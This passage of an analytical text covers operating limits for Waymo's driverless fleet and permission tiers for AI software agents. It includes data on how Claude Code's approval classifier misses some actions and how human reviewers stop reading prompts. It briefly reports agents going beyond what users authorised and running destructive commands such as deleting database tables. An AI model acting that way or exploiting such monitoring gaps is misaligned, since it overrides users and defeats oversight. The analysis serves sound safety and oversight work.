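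Another remedy is for someone else to supply the missing information. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules from April 2026 that let local emergency officials send manufacturers an electronic "do not enter" zone. Manufacturers must direct their vehicles to leave the zone within two minutes. The vehicle then doesn't need to recognise a gas leak or a police operation itself, but officials have to send the message in time.

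### Restricting the domain while driving

The conditions a vehicle can handle also change when one of its parts fails. Ian Colwell and colleagues at the University of Waterloo addressed this in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (2018). Their vehicle carries a machine-readable copy of its ODD and removes conditions from it as its capabilities shrink. If the forward radar fails, the software might remove high speeds and fog from the ODD. A car in town on a clear day could continue, while a car on a foggy highway would have to find a safe place to stop. Without such a scheme, the designers would have to use the same response to a radar failure in every situation. Colwell and colleagues built a proof of concept on a research vehicle.

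Engineers have to work out beforehand which conditions depend on which parts. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, whose decision trees for a parking system appeared earlier, get these links from the hazard analysis. They take a hazard, such as the car hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and draw a fault tree of the events that could cause it. At an AND gate all the causes must occur together, and at an OR gate one is enough. They then tie each basic event to conditions such as fog, darkness, speed or a wet surface.

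They then turn the tree into a Bayesian network, a graph in which every variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. Experts fill in the tables at first, and simulation or operating records can refine them. As the car drives, the network uses the observed conditions to update the probability that the system is behaving safely.

A small network with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on 1 percent of approaches to a parking space, and a collision follows if the detector misses the person or the car brakes too late. By day in dry weather, the chance of a miss is 0.1 percent and the chance of late braking 0.2 percent. On a wet night they are 5 and 2 percent. The risk of a collision per approach is then

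$$0.01 \times (1 - 0.999 \times 0.998) \approx 0.00003 \quad \text{(dry day)}$$

$$0.01 \times (1 - 0.95 \times 0.98) \approx 0.0007 \quad \text{(wet night)}$$

If the operator accepts at most 0.0001, the car is allowed to park itself on a dry day but not on a wet night. The network can account for the combined effect of several mildly bad conditions, which a list of ranges cannot do.

But the network still estimates the risk when a sensor is missing, which can be dangerous. If the missing sensor leaves it unclear which of the two situations applies, and a tenth of approaches happen on wet nights, the network averages the two risks and gets just under 0.0001. The car would therefore continue even on a wet night, when the real risk is seven times the limit. A monitor of this kind also needs a rule that treats an unmeasured critical condition as a bad one.

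The full model of Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also includes the detector's own uncertainty, the adequacy of its tests and the completeness of its training data. Their measure of completeness is questionable because it divides the number of times relevant scenarios appear in the dataset by the total number of samples. A dataset containing only one relevant scenario, repeated ten thousand times, would get a perfect score.

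The result is a program, Open-DSC, that builds such networks and computes the scores for the object detector of a parking system. This shows that the calculation is feasible. Researchers would need trials or simulations with and without the monitor to show that a car acting on the scores hits fewer people.

### Waymo's flood limits

Waymo has changed the operating limits of its large fleet several times, and these changes are public because American manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These reports are called recalls even when no car goes back to a workshop. Waymo owns its vehicles and can change their software, maps and operating limits remotely.

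On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), records that the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

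Waymo narrowed the limits the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places in which a car might meet a flooded higher-speed road. Four days later, the company's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The filing lists the defect as present in 100 percent of them, since they all ran the same driving system. One car's misjudgment of a flood therefore suggests that the others would make the same mistake, which isn't true of a single human driver's error.

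The new limits were an interim remedy. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the company was still developing the final remedy and asked for an amended report. The pause in Georgia and Texas came in the same month, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes it to cars entering flooded streets. The April limits concerned higher-speed roads, so they may not have covered some of those streets. If so, the company had based the exclusion too narrowly on the one event it had seen.

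### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones lasted longer. The dates up to June in the table below come from the amended filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The entry for riders' return comes from SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). Most of the autumn dates come from *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's account of a later filing.

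| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until mitigations are in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
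| 8 June | The Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software |
| 25 June | Freeway operations begin to resume |
| 30 July | Waymo announces the return of freeway rides, starting in Phoenix |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows the scope of operation to avoid such closures |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes marked off with cones |
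| 10 and 11 November | Waymo adds further limits, which reach all 4,488 affected vehicles by the 11th |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stops freeway rides everywhere |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall for the closed lanes |

According to the June filing, the May events happened because the software failed to recognise some construction zones and sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the work zone. The update was meant to address both problems and to make cars slow down when they detect they may be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations so that cars would be less likely to enter zones planned in advance, and so that remote staff could help more if one did.

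A map can show planned closures before the car sets out. But the lanes that cars entered in October and November had been closed off with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, and some of those closures may have appeared too suddenly to be mapped. Traffic breaks, in which police cars weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them, are never on a map. On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get past police cars doing this on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. A limit that relies on a map does little in such cases, so the car has to recognise the closure itself.

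The three entries on 9 November came three days after the company narrowed the scope. Infobae (2026) gives the same count and interval. The entries show that the new limits did not cover all the dangerous closures, though the limits may still have made a difference.

It is hard to tell quickly whether such a limit has worked. Eight entries in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. If the limits had changed nothing, the next three days would still have passed without an entry about half the time. By the rule of three, it would take two weeks without an entry to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about 20 weeks to show that it had fallen by nine tenths. These figures are optimistic because they treat the entries as independent, whereas on 5 November three cars drove into the same closure near Burlingame.

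California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its ban on 11 November and announced it six days later. The department called the driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment. It also said the November incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions, according to CBS News. The ban covers driverless testing as well as rides, but Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo was continuing freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel. By 20 November the company was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

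The available filings and accounts don't show how far Waymo relied on judgement, and how far on a fitted risk model, to set its limits. "Weather-related operational controls" could mean a rule written by hand or the output of a model trained on trip data. The speed of the changes on 20 April suggests that people made at least the decision to narrow the limits, but they could have carried it out by moving the threshold of an existing model.

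### School buses and the human benchmark

An earlier recall started with a software change. In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's December 2025 filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped for such a bus and then set off again too early. The software had long included features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users, and afterward it sometimes classified the car as being in the bus's way.

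Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such cases found the cause. The Field Safety Committee ordered a fix on 30 October, and all affected cars had it by 17 November. On 2 December the Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

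The filing gives neither the human rates nor how much weight the Board gave them. Comparing a fleet with human drivers is a reasonable way to judge its overall crash risk, because many passengers would otherwise travel with a human driver. But even if people pass buses more often, that is a poor reason to leave a known fault in place, since a fault that engineers can remove endangers children for no benefit. Waymo had already fixed the software when the Board met, so the comparison can only have affected the decision on a recall.

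The fix may not have been enough. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that by December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least five violations after the update. Waymo released the update in stages, so some of those cars might not have received it yet. But in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering nearly 3,000 vehicles to find out whether the fix had failed. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

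Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, this time over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic. In May, one of its cars correctly stopped at an officer's signal. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and after they passed, the car drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle.

In all of these cases the cars had detected at least some of what they needed to know:

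| Situation | What the car detected | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | Water that might be too deep | Slowed down but kept going |
| Freeway construction zone | Sometimes the closure, sometimes only other hazards | Drove in at speed |
| Stopped school bus | The bus and its signals | Stopped, then set off too early |
| Officer directing traffic | The signal to stop, until other cars hid the officer | Stopped, then set off without permission |

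A monitor that only compares rain, speed and light with permitted ranges would have missed most of these failures. An operator can look up flood warnings, but the school-bus fault occurred on ordinary streets in ordinary weather. It came from how the software weighed one rule against another, so the remedy had to be either a change to the software or a ban on driving where and when school buses run.

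### A good average and a bad condition

Waymo's overall record looks very good over the same period. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) gives the company's figures as 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. In June, Engadget had reported the company's figure for serious-injury crashes as 92 percent fewer. The Los Angeles Times cites Waymo's claim, based on 170 million driverless miles, that it is 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92 percent fewer such crashes.

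These are the company's own comparisons. The trend has some outside support, though the comparison with people does not. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) includes the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which shows Waymo's crash rate per million miles falling.

The ban is consistent with the favourable figures. As in the earlier example of a fleet with 20 conditions, a low average crash rate can hide a dangerous condition, and driving into a construction zone doesn't count as a crash unless the car hits something. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven closed-lane entries. California therefore acted on near-failures, which makes sense where people work on foot beside fast traffic, because the first crash could have killed a road worker.

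The ban also has drawbacks. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed it as firmer than earlier responses, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). But he also pointed out that robotaxis need freeways to serve airports well, which is a large part of their commercial value. Some passengers will now take the freeway with a human driver. We can't tell from the overall figures whether they are less safe, because that depends on how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on freeways specifically.

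### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change that makes an existing boundary wrong. The mix of conditions can change, as when a dry summer turns into a wet autumn. The risk within a condition can change, as when a city starts closing lanes with fewer cones. The system can also change, through new software or worn sensors.

An operator can detect a change in the mix of conditions from the conditions alone, without waiting for failures. Suppose the operator has calibrated a boundary on a large set of records so that it excludes 10 percent of valid trips. Out of 500 independent trips in unchanged conditions, it should exclude about 50. If it excludes 70 or more, which would happen by chance only about three times in a thousand, the conditions have probably changed. The operator can then find out which parameter is responsible.

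A rise in risk only shows up in outcomes, and it is easy to miss if analysts look at each week separately. E. S. Page described a better method, now known as CUSUM, in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). The analyst chooses an acceptable rate of events $\lambda_0$ and a higher rate $\lambda_1$ that would need a response. If $x_t$ events occur over a distance $E_t$ in week $t$, the running score is

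$$S_t = \max\left(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t \ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)\,E_t\right)$$

The score rises in weeks with more events than expected, falls in quiet weeks and never drops below zero. The analyst raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold $h$. If the rate stays at $\lambda_0$ and the fleet covers the same distance each week, false alarms are on average at least $e^h$ weeks apart.

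Suppose a fleet drives a million km a week and normally has two near-failures in that distance, and its operator wants to notice if the rate doubles. An alarm height of 4 gives at most about one false alarm a year.

| Week | Near-failures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.01 |
| 7 | 5 | 4.48 |

The alarm comes in week 7. A rule that tested each week separately and gave about as many false alarms would have needed six near-failures in a single week to trigger, so it would have missed the rise.

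The formula includes the distance $E_t$ because fleets grow. The Los Angeles Times reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its own analysis found a falling rate per mile. An alarm based only on the number of accidents would have gone off even though the rate per mile was falling.

Miles can also be the wrong measure of exposure. Entries into closed lanes per mile will rise during the roadworks season even if the software hasn't changed. Dividing by the number of closures the cars passed would separate the effect of the season from that of the software, but the operator would need a record of closures that doesn't rely on the cars recognising them. Otherwise, closures the cars missed would be absent from both the count of entries and the exposure.

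Operators should also keep a separate score for each software version. In the school-bus case, only the software had changed. A score that pooled months of driving on the old version with a few days on the new one could have hidden the problem for longer.

### Rules for narrowing and widening

An operator who waits for an incident before deciding how to respond will be choosing under commercial pressure. It is better to agree on the triggers beforehand. A workable set might look like this:

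| Trigger | Response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| One event that could have killed someone, cause unknown | Exclude the whole class of road or weather the same day | The safety officer on duty |
| The same event, cause known | Exclude the cause, provided the vehicle can sense it or look it up | The safety officer on duty |
| A drift alarm | Tighten the threshold and investigate within a fixed time | The safety committee |
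| A repeat after a fix | Exclude the whole class again, and discard the earlier argument for widening | The safety committee, with notice to the regulator |
| New software | Keep the boundary only where the evidence still applies | The engineers and an independent reviewer |

Waymo's experience suggests that the first row should be strict, because a narrow exclusion is partly a guess when nobody knows exactly which condition causes the failures. In May the company had restricted freeway driving until it could identify the causes. On 6 November it tried to exclude the closures that looked dangerous while continuing to use freeways, and three more cars drove into closed lanes within days.

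Widening needs more evidence than narrowing, because a mistaken widening can injure people. Before readmitting a condition, an operator should be able to show that:

1. engineers can explain the events that led to the exclusion;
2. the new software handles recordings of those events, and of similar events that it was not tuned on;
3. supervised vehicles have driven in the excluded condition, because the driverless fleet no longer produces any data there;
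4. the return will happen in stages, with a written rule for stopping it.

Software that has learned to recognise the cones in seven recordings from May could still fail in October at a lane closed by a patrol car. A good test set would vary the cones, the signs, the lighting and the vehicles that block the lane.

The person who approves widening the boundary should not be responsible for revenue. At Waymo, the Field Safety Committee imposes restrictions quickly and a Safety Board decides on recalls. This division is sensible if both bodies are independent of the commercial side, but the filings don't describe who sits on either one.

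In California, regulators must also approve a wider ODD. The DMV approved a larger one for Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. Waymo then had to submit an updated passenger safety plan to the California Public Utilities Commission, which approved it on 14 August 2026 (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Getting the expansion through both agencies took almost nine months, compared with less than a day for the flood limits, although Waymo supplemented its application during that time.

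That difference is reasonable in principle, but an operator who expects to wait months for permission to widen the boundary again may hesitate to narrow it. Regulators can reduce this problem by using a lighter approval procedure for companies that narrowed the boundary voluntarily than for those they ordered off the road.

California's April rules let the DMV limit a fleet's size, speed, operating area and the weather it drives in, without suspending the permit. Manufacturers must also report miles driven, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, which gives the department some of the near-failure counts and exposure data it would need to check for drift itself.

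The same rules require cars to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one before a company can apply for commercial deployment. Even 50,000 miles without a serious event would only support an upper limit of about one such event per 17,000 miles. The testing can expose a badly flawed system, but most of the argument for safety has to come from the company's safety case.

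CBS News reports that to have the freeway ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. That condition would be easier to judge if the department set a numerical standard, such as a required number of supervised encounters with different kinds of closures and a maximum number of failures.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

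American medical device regulators have a procedure that could shorten such negotiations. In December 2022, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer may later make the changes described in the plan without applying again. Other changes that would normally need a new application still need one.

In its December 2024 guidance on plans for modifying devices that use AI, the FDA asks for three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together. The agency wants a limited number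 of changes that the manufacturer can test, and the device must keep its intended use.

For a hospital's X-ray software, a plan might allow the company to add a new type of scanner once the software reaches a stated sensitivity on images from that scanner. The company would then widen the operating regime under a rule the regulator has already examined.

A plan for the conductorless shuttle could work the same way:

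| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Raise the rain limit at 8 mph from 4 mm/h to at most 9 mm/h, in steps of 1 mm/h |
| Test for each step | 299 supervised braking runs at the new limit, all leaving at least 3 m in front of a moving dummy |
| Impact | Check that passengers can still board safely and that remote staff can see through the cameras |
| Reversal | Return to the previous limit after any run or trip with a gap below 3 m |

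As in the earlier binomial test, 299 independent runs without a failure support a limit of one failure in 100 with 95 percent confidence. Across all five steps in the plan, the chance of approving an unsafe limit stays at or below 5 percent, because the steps come in a fixed order and the operator must stop at the first one that fails. To reach any unsafe limit, the shuttle would have to pass the tests at the lowest unsafe limit, which has at most a 5 percent chance of happening. This bound no longer holds if the operator may repeat a failed step until it succeeds, so the plan should require an engineering change and a new review after a failure.

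The 299 runs must also represent the rain in which the shuttle will operate. Runs done in one afternoon on one stretch of road with new tyres would meet the wording of the plan but would not support the conclusion, so the protocol should specify how the conditions must vary.

Unlike EASA's Issue 02, the FDA's guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people make. For a vehicle boundary, it seems prudent to automate only the narrowing, because an unjustified widening could expose the whole fleet to a dangerous condition overnight, while an unnecessary restriction prevents some trips until a person reviews it.

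## Setting trust levels for software agents

The shuttle's change plan works because engineers can measure rain and raise the limit one step at a time. They rarely have such a scale for an agent that writes code or manages accounts. The agent works with whatever files, websites and messages it opens, and nobody can list in advance everything a web page might contain. The same action can also be harmful in some places but not others. An agent that routinely sends code to a team's private repository would leak that code by sending it to a public one.

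Developers usually define an agent's operating regime by the action (reading, changing, sending, paying), the resource it affects, and how easily someone could undo the action. They then constrain the agent mainly through the trust level rather than the operational design domain (ODD).

### Extending the ODD to AI in general

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes defining an operational design domain (ODD) even for general AI systems. She argues that nobody can assess a general model for every conceivable task, so developers should describe each intended use and assess its risks separately, just as aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. Her description has five categories. The last column of the table applies them to an invented agent that keeps a small firm's books.

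| Category | What it covers | Bookkeeping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use | Finance |
| Users and agents | Everyone who uses, builds or oversees the system, or whose data it handles | The bookkeeper, and customers named on invoices |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | Invoices that arrive by email |
| Protected characteristics | Attributes such as age, disability or race | Customers' names that suggest their ethnic origin |
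| Assets | What the organisation could lose | The firm's bank balance |

Khlaaf is especially wary of the phrase "human in the loop", which she thinks often leaves unclear what the person is there to do. She takes nine roles from an earlier typology: corrective, resilience, justificatory, dignitary, accountability, stand-in, friction, warm body and interface link. A person in the corrective role fixes errors, for example, while one in the friction role slows the system down. It is useful to ask which role a person fills when they click any approval button. If the bookkeeper is there to catch wrong payments, they need the time and information to recognise them. If they are there for accountability, their approval settles who takes the blame but may not make the payment any safer.

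The categories are less useful as a boundary, because Khlaaf's ODD is closer to a checklist for hazard analysis than to a rule that an agent could follow. "Finance" covers both reading an invoice and paying it, and software can't check most of the other categories before each action. Khlaaf tests nothing and leaves estimating the likelihood of each harm to later work.

### Levels based on the user's role

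Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what the user does:

| Level | User's role | Bookkeeping agent |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The bookkeeper does the books and asks for help with single entries |
| L2 | Collaborator | They divide the invoices, and the bookkeeper can take over any of the agent's |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the bookkeeper for advice |
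| L4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck or needs a password or a signature |
| L5 | Observer | The bookkeeper can read the log and switch the agent off |

Designers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from how capable it is. A very capable agent has a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Autonomy can also be distinguished from agency, which depends on the agent's tools. A program that can only do sums has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

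Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. Testers choose a required success rate and first run the agent without a user. If it reaches that rate on all the main tasks, it is at L5. Otherwise they add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it does, and the least help it needs determines its level.

This procedure partly measures skill, which fits poorly with the idea that autonomy is a design decision. An agent that never asks for help but often fails would not reach L5, even though it would act without human involvement once deployed. The success rate also doesn't show what happens when the agent fails. An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time might stop harmlessly or delete accounts in the other 5 percent.

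One level per agent is also too coarse for many products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from L1 to L4 depending on the mode the user selects.

### Fixed tiers for one agent

Experts can avoid this problem by giving each kind of action its own tier. The bookkeeping agent might have these:

| Action | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read files in the accounts folder | Act freely | Reading changes nothing, and the folder holds only what the agent needs |
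| Edit files in that folder | Act, then report | The system keeps every earlier version, so the bookkeeper can undo a mistake |
| Send a message to a customer | Ask first | Nobody can recall it, and it might disclose another customer's data |
| Spend money | Ask first up to \$200, never above | The firm may not recover a payment to the wrong account |

The tiers depend on the resource as well as the action. If the folder also held payroll records, reading them should require permission. Actions can also interact, as speed and rain did for the shuttle. Reading a salary list and emailing a customer may each be acceptable, but an agent that does both could disclose the salaries. A careful expert would add a rule that moves emailing to a stricter tier once the agent has opened a confidential file.

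Sometimes the firm can change the action instead of the tier. If it holds every outgoing message for ten minutes, the bookkeeper can still stop a bad one, so routine payment reminders could move to "act, then report".

With hundreds of actions, experts need a more systematic way to assign tiers. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) computes a weighted sum of several risks, including the number of resources affected, the extra privileges needed and the sensitivity of the data. *SoK* (2025), a review of how agents get permissions, instead takes the largest of three scores:

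$$R_P = \max(r_{\text{conf}},\ r_{\text{rev}},\ r_{\text{scope}})$$

The scores measure how confidential the data is, how irreversible the action is and how far its effects could spread. Suppose deleting the only copy of a small file scores 1, 9 and 1 out of 10, and changing a shared template scores 5, 5 and 5. An unweighted sum ranks the template change as riskier, by 15 to 11, while the maximum ranks the deletion as riskier, by 9 to 5. The maximum seems better for setting permissions, because a lost file is just as hard to recover if nobody else used it. However, the maximum treats an action with three moderate risks as no worse than an action with one.

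Software developers seem to think similarly. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several were less comfortable letting an agent write than read, and were especially cautious about deletion. They also considered whether a request fitted the task, which a fixed tier can't reflect.

More generally, fixed rules cannot express many of the restrictions that developers want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates what share of the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files could be enforced by the product's built-in permission controls. An automatic classifier put the share at 16.6 percent. That figure is too high, because human annotators agreed with only about 35 percent of the classifier's matches. The controls cannot enforce a rule such as "never commit secrets", which depends on a file's contents, because they check only the command, path or web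 domain.

### Widening permissions from a record

An operator can also start with strict tiers and relax them as the agent builds up a record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing this for one class of action at a time and keeping a separate record for each class, showing what the agent proposed, what the person changed and how it turned out. The record should include proposals that nobody carried out, or it will leave out the agent's worst ideas.

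The book reports that one practitioner suggests widening an agent's permissions once a person approves about 95 percent of its proposals unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports this figure. Sample size matters at least as much as the cutoff. An approval rate of 90 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of 56 to nearly 100 percent when it is based on 10 proposals, and 82 to 95 percent when it is based on 100. The agent would need 59 approvals in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that its true approval rate is above 95 percent.

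Other designs compress the record into a single trust score. In *AgentCap* (2026), the score $t$ lies between 0 and 1 and changes after every action:

$$t' = t + 0.01\,(1 - t) \quad \text{(normal)}, \qquad t' = 0.7\,t \quad \text{(anomalous)}$$

An agent starts with a trust level of 0.8. Three anomalies in a row lower it to 0.560, 0.392 and then 0.274. The agent loses permission to write after the second anomaly and goes into a sandbox, an isolated environment, after the third. Trust recovers slowly, taking 79 normal actions to rise from 0.560 back to 0.8.

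But the formula treats all normal actions alike, so 79 harmless file reads would make up for one serious error. An agent that misbehaved on every hundredth action would never fall below about 0.59 and would keep its permission to write indefinitely. That might be fine if the anomalies were typing errors, but not if each deleted a customer's account.

The settings also strongly affect how soon an agent is sandboxed. Across the 23 configurations *AgentCap* tested, it took from one to ten anomalies. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) combines trust, stability and risk into a score with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, and states that these weights have not been calibrated. Its six levels of authority exist only in simulation and don't control actual permissions. In both designs, people choose the numbers that define the scale, and the agent's record only moves the agent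 along it.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code is the best-documented example of learned approval. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, published the figures below and has an interest in good results.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let their agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns against 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting when needed. That is plausible, but people who had bad experiences may have stopped using the product and would then be missing from the experienced group.

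The study also covers 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons.

In "auto mode", a classifier takes over most of the approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

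1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the developer can review and undo them.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

The classifier is itself a language model. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that persuasive reasoning can't influence the verdict. A fast filter that leans towards blocking checks each action, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. Anthropic reports these error rates:

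| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The overeager actions came from real sessions in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. They are the most relevant test, but there are only 52 of them, so the true miss rate could be between roughly 8 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

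The slower second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but misses more dangerous actions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are, which Anthropic doesn't report. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would prevent about 780 needless blocks for each extra miss. By the reasoning used earlier for thresholds, it would then be worth using only if a miss did less harm than about 780 needless blocks. That would probably be true for a developer fixing a hobby website, but it might not be for a bank.

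Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares how well the classifier and people stop dangerous commands. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts (the earlier account gave 93 percent). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent. The testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

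These results show convincingly that people stop reading prompts. They are weaker evidence about careful reviewers, because the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command. The developer Simon Willison points out that auto mode would still have let 11 percent of the commands through. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems by hand.

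The evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more trivial events in auto mode, its percentage would be lower without any reduction in harm.

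*"Shall We Approve?"* (2026) reports an outside test in which auto mode made a different kind of error. It allowed two commands that users had explicitly requested, although one also overwrote source code and the other deleted three database tables. The test used a different model for the classifier, so Anthropic's version might have done better. The paper's remedy is to run each command in a sandbox first and show the approver what changed. With that evidence, the approver blocked both commands, and the agent backed up the database before running the part that was needed. Approval took about three seconds with or without the evidence.

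Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### How much a clean record proves

When an agent earns wider permissions through approvals, those permissions are only as reliable as the reviews. Suppose an agent proposes a dangerous command one time in 20. If its reviewer catches every dangerous command, the agent has a 0.6 percent chance of getting 100 approvals in a row. If the reviewer catches only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance is 51 percent. A long run of approvals from an inattentive reviewer is therefore little evidence that the agent is safe.

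Operators can respond by testing the reviewers too. They could occasionally show reviewers a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as the research vendor did, and disregard approvals from anyone who approves too many of these. They could also ask for approval less often, and for larger pieces of work. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests, which suggests that they do read the plans.

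Another problem is that a clean record may consist mostly of easy work. If 0.8 percent of an agent's actions are irreversible, a clean record of 1,000 actions contains about eight irreversible ones. By the rule of three, the whole record supports an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the overall failure rate. For the irreversible actions alone, the upper bound is 31 percent. Keeping a separate record for each type of action prevents the 992 easy successes from counting as evidence about the other eight, but there may never be enough evidence about the rare actions. For these, it makes more sense to set a fixed limit that applies whatever the agent's record. Claude Code has "hard denies" of this kind for sending code or secrets to outsiders, which the classifier is designed never to approve.

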